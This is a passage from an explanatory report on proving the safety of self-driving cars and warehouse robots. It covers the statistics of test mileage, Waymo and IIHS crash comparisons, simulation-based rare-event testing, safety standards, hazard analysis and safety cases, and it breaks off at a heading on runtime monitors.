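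e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives n = ln 20 ÷ λ, or about 3/λ

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this to American roads, which had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. They found that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

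Each death during the test raises the number of miles required. After one death, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and the company would need 435 million miles. After two, it becomes about 6.3, and the company would need 580 million. Testing for milder outcomes takes much less driving because they are more common. At 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough.

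Driving any of these distances would show only that a fleet is probably no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet with a true death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would need about 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving that it was safer, and more than 11 billion for an 80% chance. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Larger improvements take fewer miles to prove. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths would have a better than 80% chance of showing that it was safer within about 580 million miles.

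The human benchmark also changes over time. It was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, and *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives 1.34 for 2022. At the 2022 rate, the required failure-free distance falls to 224 million miles, even though the robot has not changed.

The same formula works for hours. Suppose a warehouse operator wants no more than one serious injury per 10 million hours of pallet-vehicle operation. Showing this would take 30 million hours without a serious injury. A site with 40 vehicles, each working 16 hours a day for 300 days a year, would need 156 years. A manufacturer with 3,000 vehicles in use could reach the total in about two years, but only by combining hours from sites as different as a cold store and a furniture depot, as if their conditions were the same.

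### Why software engineers gave up on this method

Two papers from 1993 had already reached a similar conclusion about software for aircraft and other critical systems. One of them, Ricky Butler and George Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered targets as strict as one failure per billion hours. By the formula above, a single computer would have to run without failure for about 340,000 years to show that it met that target. Butler and Finelli pointed out that engineers who combine several less reliable programs can calculate the reliability of the whole only by assuming that the programs fail independently, which nobody could confirm without equally long tests. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs had already shown that independence is a poor assumption.

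Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, used Bayesian statistics, which start with a probability for each possible failure rate and update it as evidence arrives. If every rate is equally plausible at the start, the chance of m more miles without failure after n failure-free miles is

n ÷ (n + m)

A fleet that had driven 275 million miles without a death would therefore have only a 50% chance of driving another 275 million without one. This is consistent with the 95% figure, because the company can be fairly sure that its death rate is below the human rate and still have an even chance of a death in the next 275 million miles.

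Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims much greater reliability than the test record supports must have had strong reasons to expect it before testing, such as a simple design or a good record with similar systems.

### Adding what engineers already believe

Conservative Bayesian inference includes such reasons without overstating them. Peter Bishop, Littlewood and colleagues set it out in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), and Xingyu Zhao and colleagues later applied it to self-driving cars. An ordinary Bayesian calculation needs a probability for every possible failure rate, which engineers cannot justify. The conservative method needs only one or two statements about the failure rate, and uses the least favourable set of probabilities that fits them.

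Suppose engineers have a confidence of θ, before any driving, that their car's death rate is at most ε, a tenth of the human rate λ. In the least favourable case, the good cars all have a rate of exactly ε, and the bad ones are only just worse than λ, which makes them hardest to detect. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers is

θ ÷ (θ + (1 − θ) × e^(−(λ − ε)n))

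The table shows how many miles without a death would raise this to 95%, using RAND's benchmark.

| Confidence before driving | Miles needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 524 million |
| 50% | 300 million |
| 90% | 76 million |

Strong prior evidence can save about 200 million miles of testing compared with RAND's figure, but weak evidence increases the mileage needed. At 95% prior confidence the car would need no test, so the result is only as good as the engineers' grounds for that number. A single death also reduces confidence to almost nothing, because the method makes the least favourable assumption, that a good car would practically never have had one. Engineers can avoid this by also stating an upper limit on how safe the car could be, but they must then justify that number too.

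### Where the assumptions fail

All of these formulas assume a constant failure rate, but companies keep changing their software. Waymo had driven 170.7 million driverless miles by December 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). By June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million, more than a third of them in the previous six months. Even if Waymo had not changed its software in those six months and there had been no deaths, those 100 million miles would only have ruled out a rate above 3 deaths per 100 million miles, almost three times RAND's benchmark.

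Waymo pools the miles driven by all its software releases, because dividing them would make the comparison less precise. The pooled record is a reasonable measure of what the fleet has done so far, but it is weaker evidence about the next release, since an update can introduce a fault, as one did before Cruise's bus crash. A company could treat the old record as prior evidence about the new version, but it would then have to argue that the new version is similar enough to the earlier ones.

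The operating domain grows too. If 1% of a fleet's 275 million miles were in heavy rain, that would be 2.75 million miles, and having no deaths in those miles would only rule out a rate above 109 deaths per 100 million miles in heavy rain. Waymo's published comparison covers only surface streets, because the company has driven few miles on freeways, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

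Finally, test conditions are seldom a random sample of the conditions a robot will face in use. A warehouse operator might test its vehicles mostly at night, when the aisles are empty. If people were present for only a tenth of the 30 million hours, only 3 million hours would provide evidence about safety around people. Rare events make this problem worse, because the situations missing from the test may be the dangerous ones.

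### What robotaxi crash records show

The largest comparison with human drivers is Waymo's own, which covers the 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026 in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo bases its human benchmark on police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same areas, and adjusts it to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Waymo counts every crash in which someone made contact with its car, whoever was at fault.

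It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 82% fewer in which an airbag opened in any vehicle, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The any-injury figure is based on about 183 crashes against 1,024 expected, so its 95% interval is narrow, at roughly 79% to 85%. The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes against 58 expected, and its interval is wider, at roughly 85% to 99%. Both intervals treat the human benchmark as exact.

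The table breaks down the injury crashes by type.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| Sideways, between vehicles | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
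| Secondary, after another collision | 55 | 23 | −59% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | −82% |

The improvement is smallest in front-to-rear crashes, where a careful driver can still be hit from behind.

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examined crashes from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even trivial contacts to NHTSA until the agency raised the threshold in June 2025, while human drivers often don't report them. The researchers therefore read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors and the company name on the car.

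They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles. The rate was 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is 68% lower, though allowing only for chance, the reduction could be anywhere from about 60% to 76%. Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and other vehicles rear-ended them 40% less often.

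Waymo's cars drove fifty million miles, while human drivers covered 222 billion in the same places and years. The precision of the comparison depends mostly on the smaller group, so almost all of the uncertainty comes from Waymo's 64 crashes. Ten times as many human-driven miles would barely reduce it.

### How far to trust the comparisons

The two studies disagree about San Francisco. Waymo reports its largest reduction in injury crashes there, at 90%. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) gives a reduction in all police-reportable crashes of only 35% in San Francisco, against 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. (Austin's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers, but on a small sample.)

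Several differences could explain this. The studies count different crashes, and Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistencies in which crashes count as police-reportable may be responsible. Teoh and colleagues also compared Waymo's cars with drivers across the whole urban area, without adjusting for the dense streets where robotaxis spend much of their time. That probably makes Waymo look worse in San Francisco. Waymo's adjustment addresses this, but it gives the company's analysts more influence over the benchmark.

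Neither study is fully independent of Waymo, which supplied both the mileage and the crash descriptions. In a single-author preprint, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify thousands of reports to NHTSA and found reason to worry about the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle, but the model reached that conclusion from the company's description in only seven. Among crashes whose reports named a police agency, nearly half looked too minor to report, mostly because the descriptions didn't mention the police.

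Human readers may be harder to mislead than the model, and Teoh and colleagues also used the separate airbag records. They counted 64 police-reportable crashes for Waymo, compared with the 203 it would have had at the human rate. To reverse that result, they would have had to overlook more than two-thirds of Waymo's crashes.

Jang's own comparison doesn't need mileage, because it covers only the types of crashes that occur. The share of crashes that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers, depending on the definitions. The IIHS rates imply a ratio of about 0.47, which is within that range. Jang's data also include companies that don't publish mileage, although most of the driverless crashes were Waymo's.

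Empty cars explain part of the difference in injuries. A robotaxi has no driver to hurt, and about half of the driverless crashes involved a car with no passengers. In Jang's sample, someone was injured in 66% of the human-driven crashes and 28% of the driverless ones, but in 44% of the driverless crashes where the robotaxi was occupied. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap in severity. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is inside, and that its airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as its injury crashes. This is a good answer for the overall result, but empty cars still account for some of the difference in injuries.

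Waymo also assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported. Without correcting for this, its 82% reduction would be about 74%. The serious-injury and airbag figures have no such correction, so the conclusion does not depend on it.

Crash counts omit dangerous behaviour that does not end in a crash, such as driving past a stopped school bus. Outsiders also cannot calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because, IIHS notes, those companies do not publish their driverless mileage. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Teoh and colleagues largely agree, and call their method of reading every description unsustainable as fleets grow.

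### Deaths

Nobody can yet usefully compare deaths. The IIHS data included no fatal crashes, but at RAND's benchmark rate, only about half a death would be expected on average in 50 million miles, so a fleet no safer than human drivers would also have had a good chance of none. Waymo says it has driven too few miles to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it combines them with serious injuries.

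Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure assumes no deaths. According to news reports, a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco in January 2025, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another vehicle. The Waymo appears to have done nothing wrong, but a fair comparison has to include such deaths because the human figures do. With one death, the company would need 435 million miles, and with two, about 580 million. At its recent pace, it would pass 580 million around the end of 2027, and those miles would come from many versions of the software. RAND's benchmark also covers freeways and motorcycles, so a careful comparison would need a local figure.

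### The Santa Monica collision

Companies can also estimate what a human driver would have done in the same situation. Waymo did this after one of its cars hit a child crossing a street near her school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before contact, and that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

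The difference is important because an impact at 6 miles per hour has less than a fifth of the energy of one at 14. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 miles per hour and 1.3 metres to slow to 14, so the human driver in the model starts braking only 2.3 metres, or about 0.3 seconds, later. Software could plausibly react that much faster than an attentive person, but a small change in the assumed reaction time would change the result considerably.

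The comparison also assumes that the human driver starts at the same speed as the Waymo car. A careful driver might have slowed down before the child appeared, because other children and a crossing guard were nearby. Assuming a one-second reaction time, the modelled driver would have stopped about 1.5 metres before the point of impact if they had been travelling at 12 miles per hour instead of 17. Waymo's claim may be right about braking, but it doesn't settle whether the car was going too fast.

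NHTSA is investigating how the car is meant to behave near schools at drop-off times, including its speed. According to Land Line's summary, the NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the 17 miles per hour and add that the child had got out of a car in a queue and crossed in front of it. The summary doesn't give the speed at impact. The NTSB's inquiry was still open in March 2026.

### Simulation and the search for rare failures

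In simulation, engineers can repeat a scene thousands of times with different speeds and positions. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

This is good evidence that the software avoids some common human errors. But the researchers started from crashes that human drivers had failed to avoid, so the test cannot reveal situations that people handle easily and software does not. For example, a Cruise car pulled over with a pedestrian underneath it, which few human drivers would have done.

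Simulation saves the most time when engineers focus on dangerous moments. Suppose a worker steps out close in front of a pallet vehicle once every 10,000 hours, and the vehicle hits the worker in one of every 1,000 such cases. That is one collision per 10 million hours. Engineers would need 30 million collision-free hours of ordinary operation to support that rate. If they simulate only the step-outs, 3,000 cases without a collision are enough, because each represents 10,000 hours of operation.

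Engineers seldom know in advance which moments are dangerous, so they let a program search for them. The program makes risky events more common than they really are, and then corrects the result by giving each simulated run a weight:

weight = real probability of the event ÷ probability used in the test

If the real probability of a step-out is 0.0001 per run and the test raises it to 0.5, each collision that follows a step-out counts as 0.0002 of a collision. With correct weights, the estimate is right on average even though unusual events are overrepresented in the test. Statisticians call this importance sampling.

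Jonathan Uesato and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, used this approach to test learned policies for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. A good policy fails so rarely that its weaknesses are hard to find. The researchers therefore trained a second network to predict failures, using data from earlier versions of the policy that failed more often. They then tested the final policy mainly in situations where the network predicted failure. They found failures and estimated failure rates in minutes to hours instead of days.

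In *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Shuo Feng and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding traffic instead. Their simulated vehicles mostly drive normally but learn when a sudden manoeuvre would be most likely to cause a crash. The researchers made this learnable by removing the uneventful moments from the training data. They then drove a real automated car on test tracks while its software received simulated traffic. The method estimated crash rates 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. If the same saving applied to deaths, 275 million miles of driving would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000.

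Those savings depend on knowing how often each event happens. If workers step out ten times as often as the engineers believe, the true risk is ten times their estimate, however many runs they simulate. The simulator also has to reproduce the failure. One that varies the movement of vehicles will not reveal that a detector performs poorly in low sun unless the simulated camera images include low sun.

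Adversarial search is better at showing that a robot is unsafe than that it is safe, because a search that finds nothing is hard to interpret. Uesato's method could miss a failure that appears only in the final policy, because it relies on failures in weaker versions. After engineers fix the failures that a search found, passing the same tests is weak evidence that no others remain.

### Is better than the average human enough?

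Even if testing could measure a robot's safety perfectly, people would still have to decide how safe it has to be. Supporters of early deployment argue that waiting leads to more deaths. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. Waymo cites a RAND model in which deploying cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

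Suppose human drivers cause 1,000 deaths a year in the kind of driving that robots could take over. Robots that are 10% safer than those drivers would save 100 lives a year. If the robots will be 50% safer in five years whether or not anyone deploys them today, deploying them now would save 500 lives by then without delaying the improvement. If deployment helps engineers improve them faster, it would save more.

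The result reverses if early crashes delay the better robots. Two extra years without the 50% improvement would mean 1,000 more deaths, twice the number early deployment had prevented. Such a delay has some precedent, since Teoh and colleagues note that the Uber and Cruise crashes were enough to reduce public confidence and end both programmes.

Critics also argue that the average driver is a poor standard. Streetsblog USA called the human safety bar "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. The average includes drunk drivers, and Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol is a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If drunk drivers hypothetically cover 2% of all miles, everyone else has a death rate about 40% below the average. A robot 20% safer than average would then have a death rate a third higher than a sober driver's. But robotaxis would replace some drunk drivers too, so the average is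 the right benchmark for the total number of deaths. For a passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a ride with a careful friend, the right comparison is a sober driver.

Average risk can fall while some people face more danger. Philip Koopman argues in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2022) that a fleet could reduce total deaths while killing more pedestrians, and that a good overall record would not excuse driving that people would call negligent in a human. Waymo's figures show no such increase in harm to pedestrians so far, as its injury crashes with pedestrians and cyclists have fallen by a larger percentage than the total. There is too little data to show whether smaller groups, such as children near schools, have benefited as much.

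Waymo's reported reduction in injury crashes is large enough to meet most proposed thresholds on the roads it has covered. The dispute over thresholds matters more for a company just starting. After 5 million driverless miles without a death, such a company could rule out only death rates more than 55 times RAND's benchmark, so its mileage could not show that it met any of these thresholds.

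## Hazard analysis and the safety case

A company that cannot test-drive its robots far enough to prove they are safe needs other reasons to expect few accidents. Engineers look for those reasons through hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways a machine could hurt someone. They can then write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting.

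### How integrity levels work

Conventional functional safety, which deals with malfunctions in electronic controls, relies more on tables than on argument. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) describes the approach for machinery sold in Europe. Engineers first try to remove a hazard through design, for example by fitting a weaker motor. They then add protective devices, such as light barriers, and warn users about the remaining risk.

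If a protective device depends on electronics or software, engineers also apply a functional safety standard such as IEC 61508. They consider each way the device could fail, rate the risk, and look up a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Tables in the standard list the design and testing measures for that level.

Suppose that about once a year, someone steps in front of the pallet vehicle and only its safety scanner can prevent a collision. If the operator will accept one such collision in 2,000 years, the scanner can fail at most once in 2,000 demands. This target falls in SIL 3, which covers one failure in 1,000 to one in 10,000 demands. The manufacturer would choose measures for SIL 3, such as duplicate circuits and strict coding rules, and an assessor would check them.

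This works well for the scanner because its task is easy to specify. The scanner must cut the drive whenever anything enters the zone, and a test engineer can put objects in the zone and check that the drive stops.

### Why learned components fit badly

Nobody can write a complete specification for finding every person in an image, because engineers would have to define in pixels what counts as a person, even one who is crouching or half hidden by a rack. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) argues that the lack of a well-defined specification prevents formal safety guarantees. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) adds that common detectors come with no specification of their errors. The labelled images often serve as the specification, but they contain few of the rare events that matter most.

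A robot can also meet its specification and still hurt someone. Uber's software followed its design when it treated an object labelled "other" as stationary. ISO 26262, the car industry's functional safety standard, assumes that the intended behaviour is safe and addresses faults that make a car depart from it.

Adler and Klaes point out that the integrity tables do not state how effective each software measure has to be. The numerical targets apply only to random hardware faults, and the standards treat every software fault as systematic. Applying the targets to learned components would not help much. A SIL 4 function may fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but common classifiers are wrong between one time in ten and one time in 1,000, even after engineers take many of the usual precautions.

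That comparison is a little unfair, because a robot gets many images of the same person and one error need not cause a failure. But consecutive images look alike, so the detector may well repeat its error.

### ISO 21448, UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800

ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), covers hazards in road vehicles that arise without a fault. It attributes them to "functional insufficiencies", the term Koopman applied to the Cruise crash. An insufficiency is a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology, and a triggering condition is whatever exposes it. In one of the standard's examples, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a car ahead. The insufficiency is the system's poor accuracy, and the triggering condition is the circumstance in which it misreads the sign.

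Engineers have to look for such combinations, then improve the design or restrict where the vehicle operates. They test known dangerous scenarios and estimate the remaining risk from unknown ones. The standard suggests evidence such as a long test run without hazardous behaviour, which has the statistical limits already described. It also leaves developers to justify how many accidents are acceptable. The 2022 edition is still current, though ISO began a study of a working draft for its replacement on 3 July 2026.

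UL 4600, a US standard for products that operate without human supervision, makes the safety case the main requirement. It contains long lists of topics the developer must consider. UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023) describes its requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, and calls for design teams to add to the lists. The third edition, from March 2023, added driverless trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Makers of warehouse robots can use the standard too, but the first edition, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), included detailed prompts only for light road vehicles.

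UL 4600 also covers safety performance indicators, which are measurements that test a claim after deployment. If a safety case assumes that workers enter an aisle ten times an hour and the site's records show forty, the argument needs revision even if nobody has been hurt.

ISO/PAS 8800 (ISO, 2024), published in December 2024, deals with AI in road vehicles. It covers wrong outputs from AI components, systematic errors and random hardware errors. ISO says it describes properties that developers can use to argue that a system is safe, but does not cover the details of specific methods such as deep neural networks. Developers therefore still have to decide which tests would support the argument. ISO has listed this first edition for revision since February 2026.

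*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) calls ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 insufficient for highly automated cars and supplements them with UL 4600 and ISO 5083. ISO 21448 covers every level of driving automation, so the objection is presumably that it lacks depth.

### Factory robots that work beside people

Industrial robots have their own standard, ISO 10218. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers the complete installation. ISO revised both in 2025, replacing the 2011 editions. The revision makes the functional safety requirements more explicit and incorporates guidance on robots that share a workspace with people, previously published separately as ISO/TS 15066. Neither part is a standard for machine learning, so a manufacturer that relies on a learned detector still needs a separate argument that the detector is safe.

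Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, complained that the earlier standards gave no specific guidance on handling the risks of learned components. Their demonstration robot arm sorts objects on a conveyor belt beside a person and learns from the person's gestures as it works. If it learns badly, it may move unexpectedly and hit the person.

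Adigun and colleagues propose listing the features of the surroundings that could affect the detector, such as the light level or the contrast between a worker's clothes and the background. A search program then varies these features in a simulator to find cases where the arm comes too close to the worker. In one example, raising the conveyor's speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres per second led to a violation of the safety zone. Engineers who tested the detector only on stored images could easily have missed this. Because this is a single simulated example, it does not show how often such violations would happen in a factory.

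### AMLAS, stage by stage

The University of York's method, AMLAS, gives developers more detailed instructions. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages, each producing part of the safety case. The table shows the stages applied to the pallet vehicle's person detector.

| Stage | What engineers do | Example for the pallet vehicle |
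|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide what the whole machine needs from the learned component | Detect people early enough for the vehicle to stop |
| 2. Requirements | Turn that need into measurable limits | Report anyone 2 metres ahead within three images |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the images | Include grey coats and crouching workers |
| 4. Learning | Train several models, test them and record the reasons for each choice | Explain why the confidence threshold is 0.85 |
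| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model independently on data its developers have not seen | Try low sun through the loading door |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole machine and plan for wrong outputs | Check what the vehicle does if the camera is dirty |

The limit of three images follows from the vehicle's stopping distance of almost 1.6 metres. If the detector first detects the worker in the third image, the vehicle has travelled 0.3 metres by then and stops just in time, but if detection takes until the fourth image, the vehicle touches the worker.

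Measurable limits don't always reflect what matters for safety. Hawkins and colleagues point out that misreading a 40 mph sign as 70 is more dangerous than misreading it as 30, although both count as one error in an accuracy score. They therefore want requirements for the outputs that a hazard analysis has linked to harm.

At the data stage, the developer has to identify which combinations of conditions are missing from the images and explain why the gaps are acceptable. In one example, 43 types of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction make 16,856 combinations.

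Hawkins and colleagues want the verification data hidden from the developers, who might otherwise train the model to handle those particular images without fixing the general weakness. Unlike the developers, the verification team aims to find realistic ways to make the model fail.

In one deployment example, they suggest that a pedestrian detector with 80% accuracy could compensate for its errors by using the majority result from several consecutive images. With five images and independent errors, the majority would be right about 94% of the time. But if the detector misses a worker because of a grey coat, it will probably miss the worker in all five images, and the vote will not help.

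AMLAS takes the acceptable level of risk as given, so it cannot correct a bad decision about the whole machine. It also focuses on models that finish learning before deployment, unlike the arm that Adigun and colleagues describe. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts the method to reinforcement learning, using a vehicle that has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle.

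Published cases show that developers can complete the process in practice, but not that it prevents accidents. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) presents a full safety case for a learned component in a pedestrian emergency braking system, and counts 34 pieces of evidence that AMLAS requires. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) reports uses in healthcare, cars and aerospace.

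### Searching for unsafe control actions

AMLAS depends on a prior analysis of how the component could contribute to harm. Traditional analyses often examine what happens when each part fails. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) identifies commands that could cause harm even if every part works. Nancy Leveson and John Thomas explain the method in the *STPA Handbook* (2018).

For the pallet vehicle, the analysts first define the loss as an injury to a person, and the hazard as the vehicle moving towards someone who is closer than its stopping distance. They then draw the control structure. The planner sends speed and braking commands to the wheels and receives the wheel speed and the detector's list of people. A site supervisor can also order a stop.

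Next, they take each command and consider four ways it could be unsafe. The table does this for braking.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The planner does not give it | A worker is in the path and the vehicle keeps moving |
| The planner gives it in the wrong situation | Hard braking makes an unstable load fall on someone nearby |
| The planner gives it too late | The worker is already less than 1.6 metres away |
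| The planner ends it too soon | The vehicle moves again while a worker is behind a pillar |

Finally, the analysts ask why the planner might give each unsafe command. For the worker behind the pillar, they would find that the planner treats an empty list from the detector as an empty aisle, even just after someone has disappeared from view. They would then require the detector to report "lost sight of a person" separately from "nobody here", and the planner to wait until it can see the area behind the pillar.

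The analysts could find this flaw on paper before anyone built the vehicle. Asking the same questions about Uber's car might have revealed that relabeling a pedestrian erased their tracking history. But the analysts need to know how the software passes information between its parts, and they have to think of the right cause for each unsafe command. STPA also gives no probabilities. It can identify "the detector misses a worker" as a cause, but not which workers the network will miss.

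### A short safety case for the detector

Adler and Klaes suggest that the developer of a learned component should first show that conventional software could not reasonably do the job and that other safeguards limit the consequences of a mistake. The developer would then argue that the chance of a dangerous error is as low as reasonably practicable and meets a stated target.

For the pallet vehicle, the top claim could be that the detector finds people early and reliably enough for the vehicle to meet the site's limit on collisions. The claim applies only to the operating domain: a dry, level, well-lit floor, trained adults on foot, and speeds up to 1.5 metres per second. The detector works alongside the ankle-height scanner.

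| Sub-claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The requirement is right: detection within three images is early enough | Braking tests with full loads, and a review of the STPA results | A worn brake or a slower computer |
| The data represent the people the vehicle will meet | A site survey, counts of images by pose, clothing and light, and checks of the labels | A new uniform or a task nobody recorded |
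| The detector performs well enough | 3,000 independent test encounters with no late detection | Test encounters that are easier than real ones |
| Monitoring catches errors and changed conditions | Tests with a covered camera and dimmed lights, and a log of scanner stops | An error that no monitor can detect |

The test in the third row would support a claim that the rate of late detections is below about 1 in 1,000, if the test encounters resemble those at the site. After deployment, the operator checks this claim with the scanner log, recording a failure whenever the scanner stops the vehicle for a person the detector had not reported. If there are five failures in 1,000 encounters, the claim is probably false.

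The safety case is weakest in its data claim for people outside the scanner's flat plane, such as a worker leaning into the aisle from a ladder. Only the detector protects that worker. If 30 of the 3,000 test encounters involve someone on a ladder and the detector catches all 30, the test rules out only failure rates above roughly 10% for such people. With two such encounters a year and a 10% failure rate, the site would have a collision every five years on average. The operator would get no warning from the scanner log, because neither sensor would have detected the worker.

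More images of people on ladders would help, but it would be cheaper for the operator to close an aisle to vehicles whenever a ladder is in use, or to fit a second scanner at chest height. Either change would make the safety case depend less on the detector.

### What auditors and regulators want

Adler and Klaes discussed safety cases for factory AI at a workshop in the German project ExamAI, with experts from industry, accident insurers and standards bodies. The main worry was that two auditors could reach different verdicts on the same case because they lacked objective criteria for accepting it. Guidelines for structuring a case also differed.

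Safety cases also faced practical objections. A complete argument needs information from the component supplier, the robot manufacturer and the site operator, who may not want to share trade secrets. Very few people have a strong background in both safety engineering and data science. A checklist can be faster and cheaper because it requires less reasoning. The project recommended trial sites, support for organisations that help to write standards, and closer cooperation between AI and safety specialists. Adler and Klaes found that manufacturing, farming and mining had almost completely neglected safety cases.

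At a 2024 workshop on inspection robots, British regulators described the evidence they expect. *Autonomy and Safety Assurance in the Early Development of Robotics* (Abeywickrama, Wheeler and colleagues, 2025) reports that six regulatory and assurance bodies took part, including those for workplace safety, nuclear power and aviation. The evidence includes tests of fallback modes as well as normal operation, explicit assumptions about the robot and its surroundings, and a guarantee that operators can intervene. Tests should also show that the safety system is independent of the AI. The pallet vehicle's scanner would not be independent if the detector's computer could switch it off.

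### Objections to safety cases

Leveson has argued that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. Someone whose task is to show that a system is safe tends to look for supporting evidence and pay less attention to contrary evidence. STPA avoids part of this problem because it starts from harm and searches for causes. A company can also assign a separate team to defeat the argument, and keep a record of the team's objections and the engineers' answers.

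A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody uses. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers, and that a widespread assumption that the aircraft was safe had undermined the work. He recommended keeping such documents but making them shorter, writing them with the people who operate the equipment, and calling them "risk cases".

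Templates make this problem more likely because a developer can fill in every box without thinking about the particular robot. Abeywickrama and colleagues nevertheless favour reference cases, which would save work and spread good practice. Performance indicators are a partial safeguard because they rely on future operating data, such as scanner logs, that a developer cannot fill in beforehand.

It is also unclear how to quantify confidence in the whole argument. If the pallet vehicle's four sub-claims were independent and each had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be about 81%. But engineers cannot justify the 95%, and the sub-claims are not independent, since unrepresentative data would undermine the performance claim too. Adler and Klaes cite a review of methods for quantifying such confidence. The review found no plausible justification for relying on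 any of them when deciding which critical systems to deploy.

The best reply from supporters of safety cases is that checklists have the same weakness, but it is harder to see. A standard also rests on an argument that its measures make a system safe, but the argument is implicit, so an auditor cannot easily tell when its assumptions no longer hold. This is a good reason to write the argument down, but it does not show that people who do so build safer robots.

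There is no good evidence that safety cases by themselves reduce accidents. Britain began requiring them for offshore oil and gas installations after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. But the government also transferred offshore safety to a different regulator, so a later fall in accidents could not be credited to safety cases alone. Companies that write careful cases may also be more careful in other ways.

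Researchers could test part of the claim without waiting for accidents. They could plant faults in a robot design, give it to several teams, ask some to write a safety case and others to follow a checklist, and count how many faults each team finds. The teams would need equal experience and equal time, since a safety case might otherwise appear better only because it took longer to write.

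## Runtime monitors, formal proofs and fallback behaviour

The safety case for the pallet vehicle relies on its laser scanner, which can stop the vehicle however badly the learned detector performs. Engineers use the same idea in many machines whose main controller they cannot prove safe.

### The simplex architecture

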